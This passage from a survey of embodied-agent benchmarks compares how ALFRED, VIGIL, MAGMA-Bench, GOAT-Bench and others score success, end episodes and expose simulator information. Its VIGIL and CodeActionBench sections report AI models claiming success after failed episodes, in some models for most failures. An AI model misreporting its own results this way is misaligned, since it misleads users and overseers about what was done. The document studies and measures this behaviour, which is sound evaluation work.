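| GPT-5 with HoloMind | 59.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with HoloMind | 51.2% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B alone | 6.1% | 0% |

HoloMind is the team's own agent program, with a planner, a map, a record of past experience and a component that looks for mistakes. Adding it to Qwen3-VL-32B made far more difference than then replacing that model with GPT-5. People failed a third of the episodes, so full success is a harsh standard for a routine this long. If GPT-5 had a 59% chance of meeting each of nine goals independently, it would complete fewer than 1% of episodes. It actually completed 16%, so some episodes must be much easier than others.

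LongAct measures efficiency by the raw number of steps, including those in failed episodes. One step is 0.25 m of movement, a 30° turn or one interaction with an object. The smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, averaged fewer navigation steps than GPT-5 (844 versus 1,982) but met only 7% of the checklist.

### What the improvement rate measures

Zhu and colleagues also wanted to know whether an agent gets better during an episode. Their improvement rate starts from the agent's accumulated goal-condition score at each step. They cut the run into k equal parts and fit a straight line to the score in each part, which gives k growth rates. They then fit another line through those rates, and its slope, aₖ, is positive if the agent scores faster later on. The final figure averages this over different numbers of parts:

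IR = (a₂ + a₃ + … + aₙ) / (n − 1).

When a run is split into only two parts, a₂ is the growth rate in the second half minus the rate in the first. Suppose one agent steadily meets 10% of its checklist in the first half and 50% more in the second, while a second agent steadily meets 50% and then 10% more. Both end at 60%, but the first agent's improvement rate is positive and the second's is equally negative. For most users the second agent is at least as good, since it does more of the chores early.

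A high rate therefore indicates late progress, which can have causes other than learning. An agent might explore the house first and then do all the chores, or waste the first half. GPT-5's rate of 1.70 is close to the human rate of 1.78, although people met far more of the checklist in about a fifth as many steps.

An experiment that removed the record of past experience gives better evidence. Without the record, Qwen3-VL-32B's improvement rate fell from 1.64 to 1.11 and it needed about 530 more navigation steps, but its goal-condition success stayed at 51%. The record evidently saved this agent time without helping it accomplish more.

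### TEACh: a task explained in conversation

TEACh, released in 2021, also runs in AI2-THOR. It contains more than 3,000 recorded sessions in which two people did a household task together, communicating by typed messages. The Commander knew the task and where things were, and the Follower controlled the robot. In the benchmark, an agent takes the Follower's role.

To make coffee, for example, the agent must produce a clean mug with coffee in it. In one version of the test, the agent receives the conversation and actions so far and must continue from there. The program compares the agent's changes to objects with those the human Follower made in the same part of the session, and partial credit is the share of the Follower's changes that the agent reproduces.

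The rule is still a final-state test, but the agent may need a fact that came up only in the conversation, such as which cupboard holds the mugs. The check does not measure how well an agent talks. It also depends on what one person happened to do, so an agent may fail for skipping an unnecessary change that person made.

The E.T. network completed 8.6% of ALFRED's unseen test tasks with step-by-step instructions, but only around 1% of TEACh's tasks when it had to carry out a whole task from a finished conversation.

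### HomeRobot OVMM: success by stage

In every HomeRobot OVMM (open-vocabulary mobile manipulation, 2023) task, the robot must move an object from one piece of furniture to another, such as a cup from the table to the sofa. The benchmark divides this into four stages: finding the cup, picking it up, finding the sofa, and placing the cup on it. Success requires all four, and the partial score is the share of stages completed.

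A final-state test gives the same result for a robot that never found the cup and one that carried it to the sofa and dropped it. The stages distinguish these failures, which helps a developer decide whether to work on the camera software or the gripper. The stages are easy to define because all the tasks have the same structure, but the same four stages would not fit a task like making coffee.

The original system completed the task in about 20% of trials with a real robot.

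### PARTNR: two agents and a required order

PARTNR, which Meta released in 2024, has about 100,000 tasks for a robot and a human partner, who may be simulated. *MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) describes PARTNR's constraints as spatial, temporal, and based on the different abilities of the human and the robot. For example, a task may require the pair to remove the candles from the dining table before bringing the plates. Some jobs, such as washing dishes, are possible only for the human partner.

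In the candle task, the plates end up on the table and the candles somewhere else, regardless of which the pair moved first. Because the final state doesn't show the order, PARTNR's program tracks the required relations between objects throughout the run and checks them against the constraints. The partial score is the share of these relations that the pair achieved while meeting the constraints.

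People completed 93% of the tasks, while agents built on language models completed about 30% without privileged signals. Writing a test for each of 100,000 tasks by hand would be impractical, so language models drafted both the instructions and the tests, and the simulator was used to filter out impossible tasks.

### MAGMA-Bench: tasks that change during the run

In MAGMA-Bench, an agent directs one to three simulated robots using named skills such as "take", "put" and "clean". Its 12 scenario types include laundry, making coffee and clearing a table. Some are set outside the home, such as sorting goods in a warehouse.

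The user can change the task while the robots are working. A typical interruption is to stop task X, do Y, and continue X later. Bernat and colleagues divide X into X₁, which the agent must finish before the interruption, and X₂, the remainder. The required order is then

X₁ → Y → X₂.

MAGMA-Bench checks the state at each stage and, where necessary, the order of actions in the log, because an agent could pass a final-state test by ignoring the interruption, finishing X, and doing Y at any time. Its partial score is the share of subgoals that the agent completes.

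Each of the 99 tasks has a clean version and at least one disturbed version, in which skills fail, instructions change or an interruption arrives. Conditional robustness (CR) compares a clean version with a disturbed one:

CR = tasks solved in both versions / tasks solved in the clean version.

An agent that solves 50 clean tasks, and still solves 30 of them when interrupted, has a CR of 60%. A weaker agent that solves only ten easy tasks, and still solves eight of them when interrupted, has a higher CR of 80%, because CR is calculated only over the clean tasks that each agent solved. Similarly, in the published results, Qwen3-4B, a small model that the team trained on MAGMA-Bench's own examples, had a higher CR than GPT-6.1 Sol, but GPT-6.1 Sol solved more of the interrupted tasks.

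Running the clean version twice would also help. Models can answer differently from run to run, so some of the lost successes might have disappeared without any disturbance.

On clean tasks with a single robot, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 73.5% of episodes and the trained Qwen model in 67.6%. With two or three robots, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate was similar, at 74.3%, but Qwen's fell to 11.4%. The action logs help explain the gap. When handling interruptions, Qwen wrongly reassigned or cancelled a robot's work in 22 of 27 cases. It successfully resumed a suspended job in none of 12 opportunities, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 12 of 21.

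In some stages, the agent must also answer a question, such as how many objects are in storage. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, grades the answers that need interpretation. Rejected answers account for 19.6% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures in the main comparison, including any that the grader rejected by mistake.

### Embodied-BenchForge: doing the task and remembering it

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Embodied-BenchForge, a program that builds benchmarks with the help of language models, to produce 220 household tasks in AI2-THOR. One task is to pick up a tomato from the dining table, slice it and put the slices on the counter. The agent has 150 steps, and a program checks the final state.

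The agent then answers questions about what happened, which may concern the room at the start, in the middle or at the end of the episode. A joint score called SRL gives credit for a correct answer only if the agent also completed the task:

SRL = correct answers after successful episodes / all questions.

Jiang and colleagues tested 11 models. The table shows the best three and adds a column with the success rate multiplied by the share of correct answers.

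| Agent | Success rate | Correct answers | SRL | Success × answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.7% | 74.1% | 71.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.2% | 73.6% | 61.4% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.7% | 70.0% | 55.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.3% | 59.5% | 42.7% | 43.0% |

The last two columns are almost the same, as one would expect if completing a task were unrelated to answering questions about it. For these agents, SRL adds very little to the two separate scores. The separate scores are more interesting because Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly but completed only 5% of the tasks.

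The number of questions is also unclear. The two sample episodes in the paper have 15 questions each, but every published accuracy is a multiple of 1/220, as it would be if each task counted as one question. GPT-5.5 Pro helped write and check the benchmark's material, which might give the closely related GPT-5.5 a small advantage.

### Embodied Agent Interface: separate scores for understanding and planning

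A final-state test doesn't show whether an agent failed because it misunderstood the goal or because it made a bad plan. The Embodied Agent Interface scores four abilities separately, using activities from BEHAVIOR and VirtualHome, another household simulator.

The apples and jars can illustrate all four. In goal interpretation, the model turns the instruction into formal conditions, such as "apple 1 is inside jar 1". In subgoal decomposition, it lists the intermediate states. In action sequencing, it writes the actions. In transition modeling, it states what must be true before an action and what the action changes. A model might do well on the last two and still put the apples in the wrong place because it got the goal conditions wrong.

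The goals use linear temporal logic, a notation that can express the order of events as well as the final state. The benchmark also counts particular errors, such as naming things that do not exist or attempting an action whose requirements are not met. In the original study of 18 language models, OpenAI's o1-preview had the best overall results. The models worked from text descriptions of the scene, so the scores measure planning but not perception.

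This kind of scoring requires reference answers for the intermediate steps. For the 100 BEHAVIOR activities, annotators had to watch virtual reality demonstrations by humans and match changes in the objects to a sequence of actions.

### The rules side by side, and what they cost to write

| Benchmark | What must hold at the end | Does order matter? | Partial credit | Efficiency measure | Step budget |
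|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR Challenge 2026 | All goal conditions | No | Share of conditions | Time and distances, for ties only | 1.5 × average human length |
| TEACh | The required object changes | No | Share of changes | Path weighting | 1,000 steps or 30 failed actions |
| HomeRobot OVMM | Object placed on the right furniture | Yes, four stages | Share of stages | Steps taken | 1,250 |
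| PARTNR | All required relations, within the constraints | In some tasks | Share of relations | Steps taken | – |
| Embodied Agent Interface | Depends on the ability tested | In some goals | Separate score for each ability | – | – |
| LongAct Bench | Every item on the checklist | No | Share of objects | Steps taken | 16,000 |
| MAGMA-Bench | All stages completed | Yes | Share of subgoals | – | – |
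| Embodied-BenchForge | All goal conditions, plus a correct answer for SRL | No | None in the main scores | Average steps | 150 |

The budgets in the last column use very different units. A forward move in LongAct covers 5 cm, while one step in Embodied-BenchForge can take the robot to a named object. In BEHAVIOR, each step is a tiny movement of the whole robot. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) allows one second of computing time per step and about 10.85 hours in total for the longest task, or roughly 39,000 steps. At the demonstrations' rate of 30 steps a second, this is about 22 minutes of activity in the simulated home.

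More detailed rules take more work to write. Before BEHAVIOR's program can check whether food is cooked, someone has to specify which foods can be cooked and at what temperature. Li and colleagues' database of such facts has tens of thousands of entries. For LongAct, one group of annotators wrote the checklists and another verified them. If a task requires steps to be done in order, the designer also has to decide which orders are acceptable, or the test will reject sensible ways of doing the job.

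Automation speeds up task construction. Embodied-BenchForge builds and checks 20 interactive tasks in an hour and a half. But each condition added to the success test creates another possible mismatch with the instruction. In a draft task about a hot meal, the instruction was to put the apple on the dining table and the potato on the counter, but the hidden goal required the reverse. The destinations for the egg and the butter knife were also wrong. GPT-5.5 followed the instruction with no invalid actions and still failed. In another draft, the instruction was just "Test Bed", and only the hidden goal included putting a book on the bed. Jiang and colleagues' checks caught both mistakes.

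## How an episode ends and who declares the task finished

A success condition tests the state of the simulated home, and each benchmark needs a rule for when to apply that test. Some benchmarks apply it throughout the episode and end the episode as soon as the goal is met. Others let the agent declare when it has finished. The choice of rule can change whether the same run counts as a success.

### Automatic and agent-declared endings

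EmbodiedBench ends episodes automatically, a rule that Yang and colleagues include in their formal definition of a task. BEHAVIOR's software works the same way, ending the episode when all the goal conditions hold, according to its documentation of the *predicate goal*. In the pseudocode for the evaluation loop in *EmbodiedEval* (2026), a benchmark for multimodal models, the program tests the goal conditions after each action and returns a success if they hold.

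In GOAT-Bench, the agent has to call STOP. ALFRED also has a Stop action, but an agent can succeed without using it. The file *eval_task.py*, a modified copy of ALFRED's evaluation program, shows why. The program carries out actions in a loop, which ends when the agent predicts Stop or reaches the limit on steps or failed actions. The program tests the goal only after the loop ends, and it applies the same test whatever ended the loop. (This copy replays expert demonstrations, so the lines that handle Stop are still in the file but switched off.) An agent told to put a hot potato slice on the counter could therefore do so, bump into a wall until it reaches the failure limit, and still succeed.

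EmbodiedBench also lets the agent end an episode by returning an empty plan. But the program prompts the model for a new plan only while the goal is unmet, so an empty plan meant to signal that the task is finished is always wrong. Such premature stops accounted for 13% of GPT-4o's errors in the EB-ALFRED sample. The same design prevents EmbodiedBench from detecting agents that fail to recognize that they have finished.

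### A mug in the sink

Suppose the instruction is to put a mug in the sink. The agent finds the mug and puts it in the sink with its twelfth action. It doesn't detect that the task is complete, so it picks the mug up again, leaves it on the counter and stops.

This run is a success in EB-ALFRED because the episode ends at the twelfth action, before the agent can make its mistake. The record looks just like that of an agent that would have stopped there by itself. In ALFRED the run is a failure, because the mug is on the counter when the program tests the goal. Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks maintained by the Farama Foundation, counts an episode as successful if the agent reaches the goal at any point, even if it does not stay there.

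A second agent puts the mug in the sink and leaves it there, then wanders around the kitchen until its steps run out. The table compares the two agents. GOAT-Bench agents can't carry anything, so in that benchmark's row the first agent reaches the mug and walks away, and the second waits beside it without calling STOP.

| Benchmark | When the program tests for success | Mug moved away again | Mug left in place, agent never stops |
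|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED, EB-Habitat | During the episode | Success | Success |
| BEHAVIOR | During the episode | Success | Success |
| EmbodiedEval | After every action | Success | Success |
| Meta-World | At every step | Success | Success |
| ALFRED | After the episode | Failure | Success |
| GOAT-Bench | When the agent calls STOP | Failure | Failure |

ALFRED's path-weighted score does penalise the second agent. If the expert needed 50 actions and the agent used all 1,000, it scores 0.05 for the episode.

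When success is tested throughout the episode, a state that lasts only a moment can count. For example, *Embodied Task Agents Can Perform Fine Manipulation through Tactile In-Context Learning* (2026), which tests robot arms with touch sensors, keeps its benchmark's rule for lifting a can. The rule checks the can's pose, with no separate test of whether the arm can hold it steady.

The agent can also guess repeatedly without penalty. If it doesn't know which of three counters the instruction refers to, it can put the mug on each in turn until the episode ends. It can't do this in EmbodiedEval tasks that ask a question, because a wrong answer ends the episode in failure.

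### VIGIL: separate scores for the task and the report

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a benchmark that separately scores the state of the home and the agent's verdict on it. Its 1,000 episodes take place in AI2-THOR, many in computer-generated houses, and are split evenly among eight types of task. Four types are simple: clicking on a named object, walking up to one, looking around for one that is out of view, and reporting whether one is open or closed, or on or off. The other four combine such skills, for example by requiring the agent to find an appliance and switch it on, or to clear an obstacle first.

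The agent receives only the current camera image, the instruction and a text record of up to 20 earlier turns. It isn't told whether an action worked. It must end the episode with a report containing a status word ("success", "fail", "open", "closed", "on" or "off", plus two rarely relevant ones) and a short justification. A program compares the status word with the true state of the home.

Each episode gets two scores:

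W = 1 if the goal holds at the end, and 0 otherwise;

B = 1 if W = 1 and the agent ended with a report that matches the state, and 0 otherwise.

The gap, W − B, is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the right state but did not report it correctly. The agent that left its mug in the sink and wandered off would get W = 1 and B = 0. The one that moved the mug back to the counter would get zero for both, so VIGIL's main scores don't distinguish it from an agent that never found the mug.

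Chen and colleagues tested 20 models and analysed ten of them in detail. The table gives their scores in percent. The second-to-last column is the share of completed episodes that ended without a report. The last column, calculated from their counts, is the share of failed episodes in which the model claimed success.

| Model | W | B | Gap | Completed, no report | Failed, claimed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
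| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 56.4 | 1.3 | 1 | 53 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7 | 37.8 | 8.9 | 15 | 31 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4 | 37.1 | 3.3 | 4 | 59 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.0 | 36.2 | 5.8 | 11 | 38 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking | 30.7 | 26.4 | 4.3 | 7 | 38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2 | 24.7 | 4.5 | 1 | 43 |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 29.5 | 21.3 | 8.2 | 19 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2 | 21.1 | 4.1 | 6 | 87 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 42 | 25 |
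| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9 | 17.4 | 22.5 | 50 | 8 |

For the other ten models, the gap ranges from 1.5 points (Qwen3-VL-8B) to 13.5 (InternVL3.5-30B).

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reach the right state about equally often, but Doubao's B is more than twice as high. InternVL clicked on the right object in 79% of the clicking episodes, but also reported it correctly in only 16%. After reaching a goal, it mostly kept moving around. When any of the ten models did report correctly, it took one or two steps on average, so slow reporting does not explain InternVL's low rate of correct reports.

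The results are fairly stable. When Chen and colleagues removed two warnings against premature claims of success from the prompt and reran 20 open models, no model's B changed by more than 4.8 points.

However, an agent can score above zero on W without changing anything. The open-or-closed episodes require no change, and W is 1 as long as the object is in view at the end. Qwen3-VL-2B, a very small model, has a W of 12.7%, nearly all of it from those episodes, and a B of zero.

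### Kinds of false report

The most common false report is a claim of success after a failure. Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of these claims came when the agent had made no measurable progress, such as getting closer to the object. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model either misjudges the situation or reports success as a default way to end the episode, but they can't tell from their data which explanation is correct.

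A model can also report the wrong state. In one episode, a closed microwave was in view from the start. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 reported "closed", while Doubao reported "open". Claude Sonnet 4 turned away, walked forward and reported "closed". Its answer was correct, but the episode failed because the microwave was no longer in view.

Some false reports occur because a model uses the wrong vocabulary. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a model trained for robotics, scored zero on the open-or-closed tasks because it answered only "success" or "fail". The opposite error may explain much of GPT-5.4's high rate of false reports. Only 302 of its 540 false reports were false claims of success. Under the published rules, a report of "fail" counts as correct when the task has failed, so roughly 190 of the others must have used a state word, such as "closed", where the task called for "success" or "fail". If a model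 tries to open a fridge, fails and reports "closed", VIGIL counts this as a false report even though the fridge is closed.

An agent also gains nothing under B by admitting failure, since an honest "fail" and a false "success" both score zero. Claude Sonnet 4 has a small gap even though it claimed success in 87% of its failed episodes, so Chen and colleagues warn against reading a small gap as reliability. When they recalculated B as if every episode had ended with the report "success", eight of the ten models scored lower. But the entire loss comes from the open-or-closed tasks, where "success" is never an accepted answer. In the other seven task types, always claiming success would give the highest B possible for the states these agents reached.

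Newer models judge their own work better, at least with a robot arm. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents control the arm by writing code. To end an attempt, they call a "done" function and state whether they succeeded, without ever seeing how the program scored them. OpenAI's Astra was correct in 68 of 75 attempts. Anthropic's Opus was correct in 50 of 75 in the reference setup and 42 of 75 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Both models nearly always recognised success in the reference setup. The published percentages imply that Astra correctly reported about 70% of its failures and Opus about 37%. These agents also receive data on the robot's state and contacts, which agents in VIGIL do not.

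### How limits turn slow or clumsy agents into failures

Under EmbodiedBench's limits of 30 steps and ten invalid actions, the number of errors an agent can afford in a household task that needs m valid actions is

min(10, 30 − m).

The tomato task needed 20 valid actions, so the agent could make ten errors and still finish within the step limit. A task that needs 27 allows only three. Long tasks are therefore harder in two ways, since the agent has more chances to make an error and is allowed fewer of them. A low score on the long-horizon subset may partly reflect the step limit. In short tasks, the limit on invalid actions matters more, and an agent can fail with half its steps unused.

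The benchmarks also differ in what happens when an agent reaches a limit. ALFRED still checks the state of the home, so an agent that has already completed the task gets credit. In VIGIL, an agent that runs out of steps or takes too many invalid actions gets B = 0 even if the home is in the right state. Qwen3-VL-2B exceeded the limit on invalid actions in 98.8% of its episodes, so its B of zero is not evidence about its judgement, and Chen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison.

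A limit can also hide an agent's judgement by ending the attempt before the agent makes a usable claim. *CodeActionBench* reports 70 attempts without a usable claim, 69 of which ended because the budget ran out. This is partly why Opus made fewer correct claims than Astra, since it called "done" in 63 attempts in the reference setup, compared with Astra's 72.

No one seems to have run the same household agents under several step budgets. In the closest experiment, Chen and colleagues told agents when an object was out of reach or an obstacle had blocked their way. Most agents then wasted fewer steps, which is a little like having a larger budget, but the messages also gave them new information.

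| Model | Change in W | Change in B | Change in false reports | Change in episodes that ran out without a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

For Qwen3.6-27B, B rose by more than W, so it probably failed to report in some episodes because it ran out of steps. InternVL's blocked moves fell from 11.9 to 7.4 per episode, but it still ran out of steps without reporting as often as before, so a larger step budget would probably help it little. Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer false reports and took more steps, but it seldom completed the task with the extra steps.

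For benchmarks that end episodes automatically, one set of runs with a high step limit would give the success rate at every lower limit, because the program already records the step at which each episode succeeds. This works only if the agent doesn't plan around the limit.

### Whether the agent should have to stop

Ending an episode automatically makes it possible to measure how well an agent acts, separately from whether it recognises the outcome. InternVL and Doubao find and move objects about equally well, but B doesn't show this, and a team trying to improve those skills needs to know it. Requiring a report also adds errors of format and vocabulary, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may cause failures that a plain stop command would not. Gu and colleagues, whose paper shares four authors with the VIGIL paper, use only W when they test their notes from past episodes on VIGIL,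 so their results measure what the agent does to the home, whether or not it recognises the outcome.

The argument against automatic endings is that a household robot has no program to check whether it has reached the goal, so it has to decide for itself when a mug, for example, is where it belongs. If it decides too late, it may undo its own work, and if it decides too early, someone has to finish the job. A success rate from a benchmark with an automatic ending doesn't fully account for either error, so it overstates how often the same agent would leave the home as requested if it had to decide when to stop.

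A benchmark can also run its checks without revealing the result. In *Embodied Task Agents Can Perform Fine Manipulation through Tactile In-Context Learning*, the program ends the episode when the task succeeds or fails, but reports to the agent only that the episode has ended. The agent can also end the episode voluntarily. This design would still give full credit if the mug was about to leave the sink. To catch that case, the program would have to let the agent continue and record whether the goal held at any point, whether it held at the end, and what the agent claimed. VIGIL already tracks progress at every step, so it could report all three.

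## What the simulator tells the agent

A simulator has an exact record of the home. In AI2-THOR, the record includes each object's type, its distance from the agent and whether the agent can see it, according to the *environment state* page of Ai2's documentation for the simulator. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) also lists each object's 3D coordinates and exact outline in the camera image.

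Researchers use such records to train agents, to score them, and to help them during a test. The first two uses are ordinary practice. Helping an agent during a test changes what its score means, because its success then depends partly on information that a robot would have to work out for itself.

### Training and scoring with the record

ALFRED's demonstrations come from a planner that had access to the location of every object. Shridhar and colleagues also used the true outlines of objects to train their networks to draw masks.

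*RoboAgent* uses much more of the record. Its model has five skills, and the simulator provides the correct training answers for four of them. Object positions train a skill that suggests where to look for something, and true outlines train one that locates an object in the image. A third skill describes an object's state, and its training program first removes everything outside the current view so the model doesn't learn to describe things it can't see. The simulator's messages about failed actions train a fourth skill, which judges how the last few actions went. The fifth skill, which turns commands into actions, learns from expert plans.

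During the test, the agent has none of this information, so the score measures what it can do with its camera, however it was trained. Developers can train real robots the same way. *SPOC* (2024) trained an agent in AI2-THOR to imitate a planner that knew the shortest path to every object. The trained agent uses only colour images, with no depth or position sensor, and also worked on real robots without further adaptation.

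An expert that knows where the mug is never looks in the wrong cupboard, so an agent trained to imitate it may not learn to search. *SPOC* reports that its agent learned to explore anyway, and calls this surprising. *RoboAgent* addresses this problem by including searches of several likely places in its training plans.

Scoring with the record does not help the agent as long as the agent never learns the result. EmbodiedBench is a partial exception, because an agent that knew when the program asks for a new plan could infer from such a request that it had not finished the task.

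### What help adds to the policy

Help adds another input, zₜ, to the agent's policy, which otherwise depends only on the instruction L and the history hₜ of images and actions:

π(aₜ | L, hₜ, zₜ), where zₜ = f(sₜ).

Here sₜ is the complete state of the simulated home, and f selects part of it, such as the coordinates of every visible object. A robot has no access to sₜ, so it would have to estimate zₜ from its sensors, and the estimate would sometimes be wrong.

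Researchers can measure the effect of the simulator's help in two ways. Replacing zₜ with an estimate shows how much the estimate's errors reduce performance, while removing zₜ shows how much the agent relies on it. The two effects can differ, because an agent might depend heavily on knowing its position and still do well with a position it estimates from its camera.

### ALFRED: colour images and a forgiving mask

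ALFRED's leaderboard rules allow an agent to use only colour images and the written instructions during a test. Teams may use depth images, object masks and any other simulator data only in training. A system that builds a map, such as ESCAPE, must therefore estimate distances from colour images. The agents in *AgentSpec* would not qualify under these rules because they also receive a list of nearby objects.

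The rules depend partly on trust, because the server gets only the agents' actions and can't check what the agents received. Teams are asked to report any extra input, and whether they used the alignment between the instructions and the expert's actions, which would show how much of the demonstration each sentence covers. By default, agents get the instructions as one continuous text.

Even an agent that follows the rules gets some help when it handles an object, because the simulator matches its mask to the true outline of an object in view. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels the two areas share divided by the number that either covers:

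IoU = |mask ∩ outline| / |mask ∪ outline|.

Suppose an apple covers 2,000 pixels and the agent's mask covers 2,500, of which 1,500 are on the apple and 1,000 on the table behind it. The mask's IoU with the apple is 1,500 / 3,000 = 0.5. If the table covers 40,000 pixels, the mask's IoU with the table is 1,000 / 41,500, or about 0.02. So the simulator selects the apple, although two fifths of the mask is on the table. A robot that reached for the middle of the mask might miss the apple.

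Shridhar and colleagues chose masks because they are more realistic than having the agent name an object's class, which treats locating the object as a solved problem. The mask shows that the agent knows roughly where the apple is, but not that the agent could grasp it.

ALFRED's simulator also makes it easy for an agent to track its position. Agents walk on a grid, and the simulator can replay any demonstration exactly, so an agent that counts its successful steps and turns knows where it is relative to the start without a position sensor. No rule about inputs covers this advantage, which a robot on a real floor would lose as its wheels slipped and small errors added up.

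### GOAT-Bench: depth, position and the goal's category

GOAT-Bench's depth images give the distance to whatever is at each pixel. Khanna and colleagues describe these images and the agent's position data as readings from onboard sensors, and real robots also carry depth cameras and estimate their position. The simulator therefore helps the agent mostly through the quality of the data, since it can calculate depth and position without error.

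The quality matters because mapping combines all of these readings. If the robot is at (x, y) with heading φ, and it sees a lamp at distance d and angle θ from straight ahead, it puts the lamp on its map at

(x + d cos(φ + θ), y + d sin(φ + θ)).

An error in any of these numbers shifts the agent's estimate of where the lamp is. If the heading is wrong by 6°, the estimated position of a lamp 10 m away is off by about 1 m, which is all the distance GOAT-Bench allows for success. The agent could correct the error when it got closer, if it recognised the lamp again.

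GOAT-Bench also tests how much recognition errors lower the success rate, by running Modular GOAT once with its own object detector and once with the true label of every object. The table shows the success rates in percent.

| Split | Own detector | True labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen categories | 26.3 | 56.7 | 30.4 |
| Synonyms | 33.8 | 58.4 | 24.6 |
| Unseen categories | 24.9 | 54.3 | 29.4 |

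On the unseen split, true labels more than doubled success, and SPL rose from 17.2% to 41.0%. The agent still missed almost half of its goals. Khanna and colleagues point to the parts of the system that match the goal to a stored object, plan the route and make the final approach.

Modular GOAT scores 7.5 points higher on the synonym split than on the seen split with its own detector, but only 1.7 points higher with true labels. Most of the 7.5-point gap therefore comes from objects that the detector recognises more easily.

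Modular GOAT also assumes that it knows the category of each goal, an advantage the benchmark does not give every agent. If the goal is a photograph of a chair, the agent compares it only with the chairs on its map. If the map held 200 objects, 12 of them chairs, this would rule out 188 candidates. Knowing the category helps most with photographs, because it adds nothing when the goal is a category name and little when a description includes the name.

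Khanna and colleagues also tested CLIP on Wheels, a system that compares the goal with every image it has seen. It found 16.1% of the goals on the unseen split, 8.8 percentage points fewer than Modular GOAT. But CLIP on Wheels also lacks a separate memory for each object and compares photographs in less detail, so the category may account for only part of the gap.

### How "find" reaches its target

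EB-ALFRED gives the agent no coordinates, but its "find" skill makes use of them to reach objects that have never been in view.

For this to work, the program has to match the word "tomato" to an object in the simulator's record, look up where the object is, and put the robot near it. AI2-THOR's record includes the coordinates, and Ai2 documents a "Teleport" command that can put the robot anywhere in the scene, even places it could not normally reach. A program could also plan a walk to the same spot. Either method would score the same, because "find" counts as one step however far away the object is.

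The example plans in *LoTa-Bench* (2024), whose simulator code EB-ALFRED builds on, show how this affects planning. In one, the agent goes to a potato, then to a fridge, then back to the potato. In another, it goes to a cabinet before it goes to a bowl, presumably because the bowl is inside. In neither plan does the agent look in a wrong place first. A person planning for an unfamiliar kitchen would have to include what to do if the bowl wasn't in the first cabinet.

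EB-Habitat gives less of this help, since the agent can go directly only to receptacles such as tables and counters. This is like giving a robot a floor plan with the furniture marked. The robot's owner could realistically provide that, but keeping an up-to-date list of every spoon and tomato would be much harder.

### The action menu and the error messages

The agent can also learn about the scene from EB-ALFRED's menu of 171 to 298 actions. Before looking around, it can tell from an entry such as "find a cabinet 2" that there is a second cabinet.

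The menu also makes some instructions easier to interpret. An agent told to store a "leafy green vegetable" can find "lettuce" on the menu. Without the menu, it would have to look around the kitchen for something that fits the description, and it might choose a houseplant. The common-sense tasks therefore partly test whether the agent can match an instruction to a name on a list. GPT-4o does about as well on EB-ALFRED overall without images as with them.

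The menu does not show which actions are possible at a given moment. For example, the agent can choose to pick up a mug while holding a plate, and the action will fail. The text-based benchmark ALFWorld can supply a list of admissible actions, and the prompt in *WikiSkill* (2026) includes an updated list at every step.

After a failed action in EB-ALFRED, the agent gets a message with a possible reason, for example that it is already holding something. When Yang and colleagues removed this feedback, success on the 50 base tasks fell by 10 percentage points (five tasks) for GPT-4o and by 8 points (four tasks) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

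The experiment may understate the value of feedback. If the program still called the model after each failed action, a model without the feedback messages could guess that something had gone wrong because part of its plan had not run.

A real robot could get some of this feedback on its own. In EB-Navigation, the agent learns only whether each action was valid, for instance whether it hit an obstacle. Yang and colleagues limited the feedback to this because a real robot could obtain the same signal. A robot could also tell from its gripper that it was already holding something. Written explanations of other failures are harder to justify, since the robot would first have to diagnose the problem.

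### Numbered boxes and coordinates for the robot arm

In EB-Manipulation, the program draws a numbered box around each object in the image and uses the same numbers in its list of coordinates. To pick up a star, the model finds the star in the image, reads the number on its box and looks up that number in the list.

Without the boxes, GPT-4o's success rate on the 48 base tasks fell from 39.6% (19 tasks) to 27.1% (13), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 37.5% (18) to 29.2% (14). The sample is small, but both models lost a substantial part of their score.

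The drop measures how much the boxes help by connecting the image to the list. The coordinates help separately, and probably more. The list is also sorted by one coordinate, so a model without boxes may still be able to match some entries to objects by their order across the table. For some instructions, such as picking up the left object, a model can compare the coordinates without recognising anything.

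Yang and colleagues name YOLO, a widely used object detector, as the type of detection used to produce the boxes, and describe the coordinates as estimates of the objects' poses. A robot could produce both in principle. But in their worked example with the star, the gripper closes at exactly the listed position, so the estimate was accurate enough to use without correction. With an error of a few centimetres, the same plan could miss the star.

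### The same agents with and without callable navigation

Peng and colleagues object to commands such as "teleport to the desk" because they let the agent skip navigating and lining itself up with an object. Their benchmark, NativeEmbodied, has 1,085 tasks in AI2-THOR. In the main tasks, the agent receives only the instruction, its camera images and a record of its own actions. It specifies the details of each movement, such as how many metres to go forward or how many degrees to turn.

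One main task is to put a named object into or onto a named receptacle. A separate planning test uses the same kind of task but lets the agent call navigation commands directly. The percentages in both tests are consistent with a total of 193 tasks, so the two tests may use the same ones. The table shows success rates for eight of the 15 models, which date from 2025 or earlier.

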